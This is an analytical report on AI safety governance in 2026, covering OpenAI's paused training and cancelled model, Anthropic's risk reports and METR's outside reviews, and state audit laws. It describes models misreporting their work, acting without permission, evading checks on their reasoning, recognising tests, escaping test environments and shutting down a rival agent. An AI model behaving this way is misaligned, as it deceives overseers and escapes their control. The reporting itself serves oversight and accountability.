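In August, OpenAI denied that its new measures were solely a response to the breach and described them as part of a broader tightening as models improve. Help Net Security reports that the company kept its largest training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI was right to make the run wait for better evidence, but its stated reason did not specify how much was needed, so readers could not judge whether the company had enough when it restarted.

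IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes the September pause as an urgent halt after the failure of 20 September and says it lasted 11 days. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases during the pause, so they cannot have caused it. The failure may well have led OpenAI to publish them sooner.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that testing can restrain a developer before anyone outside the company is harmed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said its decision about the model was separate from the training pause.

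Still, this was a test result, not a written safety case. Tests are good at finding this kind of problem, since a few dozen examples can show that a model misreports its work. The cancellation was probably a smaller loss for OpenAI than it sounds, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and planned to train the same underlying model further. OpenAI also didn't need a safety case to withhold a product that its customers would dislike. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

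OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar, presumably more severe, fault. The company may have had good reasons to release one model and withhold the other, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how much dishonesty would lead it to withhold a model.

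The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean the company is losing ground. An example with invented numbers shows why he might be right. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at its ordinary rate. If it recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 2% of all its tests, its ordinary rate is 4%. If a later model recognises 80% of its tests and gets the same 2% score, its ordinary rate is 10%, which is two and a half times as high.

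The assumption of perfect behaviour is probably too strong. OpenAI has reported an opposite result, in which models that reasoned more about how they were being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Until researchers know which effect is larger, a safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra could not safely assume that an unchanged score means unchanged behaviour.

Incidents and tests explain the decisions that are public so far. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping a training run because somebody could not complete a safety case, though one might exist that outsiders don't know about. The practice is only a few months old. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. If so, the delay could come from the need for a written argument or from running more tests.

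### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including Astra's system card, so he was responsible for telling the public what the company knew about its models' risks. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

Robinson thought the main problem was culture. In passages quoted by Mint, he described a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He also wrote that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he isn't especially worried about human extinction but objects to carelessness about more ordinary dangers.

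The pauses fit his description fairly well. OpenAI tightened its environments after one escape, then stopped training and tightened them further after another. Its handling of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because the company found that problem and acted on it before release. His account alone can't establish how the whole company thinks, but he was well placed to see how much time staff had to examine a model before they had to describe it to the public.

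He asked AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also asked for new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that those systems make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI's interest in safety cases partly answers the first request, since it borrows a method from aviation and nuclear power. But the Ministry of Defence used the same method, and it didn't prevent a culture that assumed the Nimrod was safe. The second request is harder to meet with a safety case, however good, because a safety case organises evidence and cannot provide a missing method of measurement.

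OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it was "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage", which is itself an ambitious safety claim. To keep this promise, the company has to know how capable a model it can safely manage, and it had misjudged that in July and again in September.

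### Limits on how capable models may become

OpenAI soon proposed making the same idea a rule for the whole industry. In the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

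They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also had a competitive reason. OpenAI's September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and the company didn't know whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards. This is a serious problem for any developer that has to satisfy only itself, because weaker evidence becomes more tempting each day it waits for better evidence. A shared rule would reduce that temptation if everyone followed it.

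To measure capability, OpenAI prefers perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which models process in small pieces called tokens. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

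Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is about 5.3, which looks better even though the two predict the passage equally well. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to the Greek news site Infocom, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

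Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This matters because OpenAI wanted to build later models by giving GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model more reinforcement learning, the kind of training its safety cases cover. A regulator that measured only the underlying model would get the same perplexity however capable or badly behaved the later versions became, so it would have to rely on the other tests to detect those changes.

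OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how reliably people can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. That could be a demanding requirement. Altman and Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and in some tests OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning. A developer with results like these might have to stop, if someone had set the pass mark beforehand.

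Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. An agreement of this kind could make OpenAI's own metric the industry standard, which is one route to regulatory capture, though publishing the metric lets rivals object to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic, called the perplexity figures a step towards a common measure.

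Amodei had published his own proposal for legal requirements a few hours earlier. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release, so a company that had to demonstrate sufficient safeguards would have to convince an outside body. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

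## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside review

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, a condition much like the one its chief executive now wants for the whole industry. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the promise to pause and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

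### The dropped promise

A promise to pause works as a safety claim because people act on it. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 could reason that the company would stop before building a model it couldn't make safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the policy change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and rules for the contents, redaction and outside review of risk reports. The AI Safety Levels, the sets of safeguards that earlier versions required, now appear in an appendix, as do the company's commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer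 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to Anthropic's log of changes, by 2 April the company had already met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how it keeps data. A company can meet goals like these by doing the work, whereas under the promise in the old policy, whether Anthropic could keep going depended on how the work turned out.

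Nathan Calvin, who also criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress about its models' break-ins, accuses the company of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei's reply, which thezvi reproduces, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also points to a delay that cost the company money. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He says this probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model it could sell, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a rival close behind or ahead, when a promise to pause would matter most.

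The new policy has a more favourable reading. Nobody can yet show that the risk of catastrophe from a frontier model is acceptably low. A company that has promised to stop until it can show this must either stop indefinitely or persuade itself that it has succeeded, and its staff would be under pressure to look for evidence of safety, as Leveson describes. In a risk report, they can write that they don't know whether the risk is acceptably low.

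This is a good argument for changing what the company claims, but it doesn't justify dropping the pause. Anthropic could have admitted that it couldn't show the risk to be acceptable and treated that as a reason to stop. Amodei argues for carrying on because he thinks Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He may be right, but that is a judgement about rivals, and better evidence about the company's own models would not settle it.

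### The argument of the August 2026 report

Anthropic wrote a practice risk report before it was required to report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company was offering in summer 2025. They found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

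The August 2026 report is much longer, at 186 pages, and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low and supports this with eight claims, most of which it states as degrees of likelihood.

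The argument separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it might have missed. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Missed misalignment could be pervasive, meaning that a model has harmful aims in nearly everything it does, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in certain situations. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but it claims only that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low.

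The rest of the argument concerns what a model with bad aims could do. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For pervasive misalignment, however, it rates prevention only "somewhat likely". The safeguards are therefore weakest in the worst case, so the argument relies heavily on the claim that this case is very unlikely.

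Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for that claim:

- experience with its earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- experiments with training that staff designed adversarially, which make it "somewhat unlikely";
- a review of how the company trained these particular models, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- tests of the models' alignment, which make it "unlikely".

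None of the four gets to "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each line of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, then

odds = (1/4) × (1/3)⁴ = 1/324

which is a chance of about 0.3%. If all four share one weakness and really amount to a single line of evidence, the odds are 1 to 12 and the chance is 7.7%, about 25 times as high. The truth probably lies in between. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed misalignment in them, and tests much like the current ones were a main way of noticing it.

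In the same part of the report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness and three other limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. A reader can match each of these defeaters to the claim it would undermine. Stein-Perlman could not have done this with most of the capability reports of 2025, because the companies hadn't written down the argument.

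The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. An AI model may well catch a gap in the reasoning, but its approval is little evidence about whether Claude models have hidden aims, since a model with such aims would have a reason to approve.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published rating of the risk from misalignment stayed the same for most of a year and then rose by one step.

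| Published | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk report | Very low |
| July 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

On 30 July, between the Opus 5 card and the August report, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its models' break-ins. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, attributes the higher risk rating to how models behaved in controlled tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the restrictions of its test environment. When several Claude agents had to compete for resources, it shut down a rival. Anthropic had also become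 more worried that models might use permissions they came across and make their actions harder to monitor. ITmedia's account does not mention the break-ins, which Anthropic disclosed two weeks after the August report's cut-off date.

Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low". The company could probably have reached that rating if it had needed it to keep operating. It chose the less flattering one, which is some evidence that authors are more candid when they don't have to prove safety. The choice was also easier than it would have been under the old policy, because the higher rating did not oblige the company to stop anything.

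The change of rating also drew attention away from more concrete admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage led with the rating and calls another disclosure more serious. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations with those models.

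*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, goes through other admissions in the August report. Anthropic had let grading during training affect models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and make that reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour while producing a real model. Agents without monitoring or restrictions had once had access to sensitive resources. Readers can understand these failures without a theory of misalignment, and the failures are probably a better guide to how carefully the company works than the change from "very low" to "low".

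### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

The next report, in February 2026, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted text, and Anthropic staff answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. On 3 March Anthropic sent METR a revised text, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews with an account of how they differed, and METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change in line with the revision.

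METR's strongest criticism concerned a different danger, that AI might automate research and development and so speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems. In its general risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR (2026) found that the report's section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

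Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 survey respondents at random, and all of them had said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The more serious problem is that the whole staff could be wrong in the same way, for example by judging the model from how they happened to use it. METR compared the survey with public evidence, including its own estimates of how long a software task each Claude model can complete. Once again, Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed the new text before publication.

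*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August argument about misalignment. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after its comments. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but not whether Anthropic left out something important.

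METR had much more material to review for the August section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

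A doubling appears to be close to the point at which Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research applies. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right. However, it left readers more confident than the company itself was that its models were below the threshold, which is a small but clear case of false assurance.

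### The evidence behind the November assessment

On the same day, 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The pace of improvement could therefore have fallen well short of doubling or well exceeded it, and the benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine which. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

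The investigation also gives a reason to distrust staff surveys. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's measured progress had roughly doubled. Both could be true, since research also depends on computing power and on waiting for results. But a company that relies on its employees' impressions could be badly wrong in either direction. In February, Anthropic had relied mainly on such impressions to conclude that the risk was very low.

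METR's staff could state their conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision but accepted that it "makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

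His reason is serious, because a published recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But with the evidence hidden, the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, since METR doesn't sell Claude models and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, though, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different view.

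### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to closer review. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks and computers at the company, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when a question of risk requires them. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

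Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It decides on redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The six team members must also keep their material confidential within METR, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see it.

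These terms are much better than the veto that Anthropic held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

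Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence for this reason. Anthropic has given some of the choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and elect part of its board. Since April the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. When thezvi wrote about the August report, the Trust had not requested a review.

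It is too early to say what the embedded team will find. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, included nothing labelled as that team's work. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, but METR had agreed to do the review before then, on the older terms. McCandlish also described the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators.

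### What would have stayed hidden

The clearest benefit of outside review was that preparing for it led Anthropic to find a fourth break-in, which the public might otherwise still not know about. When Anthropic first searched its test transcripts for break-ins, it used AI agents to choose which transcripts to examine, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, and found the fourth break-in in the missing set.

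That discovery didn't require a risk report. METR could have asked for the transcripts without one, just as one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March after attacking it for three weeks. Anthropic could also have listed its admissions about filters and training without arguing that the risk was low. Outsiders learned much of what they did through access and disclosure.

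Anthropic's written arguments gave METR specific claims to check, which access and test scores alone would not have done. METR could object to the survey of 16 people because Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job and had to say how it knew. It could object to "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had committed itself to a number. Both objections still had to come from reviewers who could see more than the public could. Ordinary readers of the August report had no reason to suspect that the private estimate was so close to two.

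METR's review of that section appeared twelve weeks after the report and sixteen weeks after the date of the report's model assessment. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. A hospital or government that acted on the August wording would have received the correction after the models described in that wording were out of date.

The reviews have changed the text of Anthropic's reports, but there is no public sign that one has delayed a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that in November METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the official review. She said that, on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards.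 McCandlish responded by promising new safety and security measures and, within weeks, another report giving Anthropic's own view of where it stands against the policy.

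## Safety statements in law: California's audit laws and the states' lawsuit against OpenAI

METR could examine Anthropic's models only because Anthropic agreed. A legislature can require every developer to accept outside review, but it has to decide what reviewers should check and what counts as a pass. California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and five weeks later eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people about the safety of ChatGPT. The audit laws let a company obtain an outsider's report that it has been careful, while the lawsuit could make a company pay for claims that its evidence doesn't support.

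### How a company's tests become the public standard

Immature evidence makes regulatory capture easier. Suppose a state agency has a year to decide which chatbots are safe enough to sell. It has no tests of its own, so it asks the three largest developers what they do. All three run similar tests, and the agency adopts those as the standard. This is reasonable, since the agency can't wait ten years for better tests. But the largest companies already comply, so the rule costs them almost nothing and doesn't make their models safer. Smaller rivals may struggle to meet it.

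The standard is then hard to improve. If researchers develop a much better test, the large companies have a reason to oppose it, because some of their models might fail, and they can truthfully say that the old test is the recognised one. If a state wrote into law the test from the first section, which missed 80% of dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 17.4% chance of being dangerous, but more people would rely on the result.

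Companies have many opportunities to influence a regulator in this way. Of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 said industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping the questions policymakers consider, and nine named information management. But Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence caused it and it is against the public interest, so both conditions need checking in California's case.

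### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor checks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. They regulate auditors, not developers. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on the register from selling or conducting the audits the law covers. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier of "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. Newsom later moved several deadlines forward to 2027.

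Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". Yet CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, gives the opposite impression. Anyone who read only the headline could easily believe that someone now has to check the models, and might worry about them less.

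A company that wants an audit chooses the auditor and pays for it. Under SB 813, the fee must be a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the result. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), doesn't treat reasonable pay as a conflict of interest, but it forbids auditors to review their own work or to look for a job with the company during the audit. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor still hopes that the company will hire it again. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

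The audits cover the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. They don't have to establish whether a model is dangerous. An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor assessing compliance with it would largely be checking whether the company had followed its own rules. If those rules called for a weak test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the company could satisfy the auditor by running that test.

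Such an audit could still catch failures like the Nimrod's unread reports or the filters that didn't run on Anthropic's contractor conversations for eleven months.

The laws rely heavily on methods the industry already uses. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. Under SB 813, an organisation applying for the higher tier proposes its own benchmarks and metrics. The agency must consider existing standards, including those published by AI companies, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This arrangement resembles the one in the example above, but the groups might still choose demanding standards, and engineers from rival companies may be quick to notice when a proposed test favours one of them.

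### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to whether an audit was performed and doesn't mention its result, so a company could tell a jury that it had commissioned one. The injured person's lawyers would presumably ask what the auditor found.

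An early version of the bill might have helped developers much more. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary, it included a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models. Someone injured by a certified model would have had to rebut that presumption as well as prove their case. If the evidence behind certificates was immature, the courts would have given legal weight to tests that nobody had shown to work.

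AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Many of the capability reports that Stein-Perlman criticised would have been more useful with such a section. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

This lets a company shop around for a clean report. Suppose a company has poor safety controls, and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If the company hires three auditors instead of one, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It can then show customers a clean report and withhold the others. A lawsuit might uncover the withheld reports, since auditors must keep their records for ten years, but by then someone may already have been harmed.

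### What California removed from the bill

In July 2026, SB 813 was more ambitious than the law that eventually passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes a version with a seven-member state commission, including two members from AI businesses. The commission would have set two kinds of standard, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The advanced standard would have included criteria for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it might affect. The final law has no commission, and the agency's main job is to decide which auditors are competent.

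Trade groups had opposed the July version. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that different states would adopt conflicting standards. After the signing, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills, similarly objecting that California was acting while national and international standards were still developing.

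In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and other trade groups also called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They had a point, but the lack of settled methods could equally be a reason to give a public body the staff and money to develop better ones. A company that wants to avoid an audit can cite immature evidence indefinitely, especially if it does little to improve it.

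It is unclear from the two texts whether the trade groups got the commission removed. Cost may have been a reason, and another bill would have created a commission to do the same work. By removing it, California gave up the part of the bill that would have produced the state's own criteria for acceptable risk, which leaves more room for the companies' criteria.

The committee names four bills that would have required independent audits in their earlier versions, including the one that became the frontier transparency act. None of those requirements became law. The committee thinks the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may conduct an audit and to what standard, not a lack of interest. If so, the 2026 laws remove that obstacle and could lead to compulsory audits. But if the main obstacle was industry opposition, the laws may become a substitute for compulsory audits, because legislators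 can now say that California has dealt with the problem.

Events in November favour the more optimistic reading. On the 18th, ten weeks after signing the laws, Newsom released recommendations from four outside experts. Under these, the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts also want California to license auditors and to consider having officials assign them to companies. Assigning auditors this way would largely end their incentive to please the companies they audit. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce new bills until December.

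### Illinois, the White House and the companies' own body

Illinois went further in its frontier AI law, SB 315. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the frontier laws in California and New York. The table compares SB 315 with California's two auditing laws.

| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois' SB 315 |
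|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers |
| Who hires the auditor? | The company | The company |
| What does the auditor check? | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | Compliance with SB 315, including its duty to follow the company's own framework, and internal controls |
| Who receives the findings? | The company | The company; two state bodies may see the report, and the public gets a summary |

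Under the Illinois law, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the full audit report, which must explain any important departure from the law's requirements and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. But the company still picks the auditor and writes the framework. The law would therefore make a company more likely to keep the promises in that framework, but would do little to improve them.

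The White House accord is less demanding. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports from that week. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it. But a company that advertises its promise and then breaks it might be deceiving its customers. American regulators have long used consumer law in this way against companies that violated their own privacy policies.

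Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. Its importance could depend on laws like California's, because an auditor required to follow widely recognised industry standards would have good reason to use one that all three companies recognise. The companies could then write the test they have to pass without any official having decided that they should. This isn't inevitable, because AB 1405 also mentions the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, as possible sources of standards. The companies' body could also do some good by publishing pass marks, which individual companies have often failed to do.

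### What the companies' support proves

OpenAI announced on the day of the signing that it supported both California laws. Critics could easily argue that a voluntary audit costs a large developer little and gives it something to show a jury. If the auditor applies standards that the developer already meets, the developer gets a public endorsement of its current practice. OpenAI has also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would give a head start to a company that has spent years building its own capability tests.

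But a company may support a law because the law is good, or because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs. In July, the committee's list of SB 813's registered supporters was mostly advocacy groups and included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The best-known trade groups opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois law, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would therefore do little to keep out small newcomers, whereas the classic theory of capture predicts that established companies will support laws that do.

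Anthropic has publicly proposed tougher rules than California's, so it is hard to describe the state's laws as simply what the company wanted. As early as June 2026, Dario Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and for the power to block or reverse a model's release. The company's accompanying proposal would have evaluators publish a review stating whether they disagree with the developer's estimate of its own risks. It also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer.

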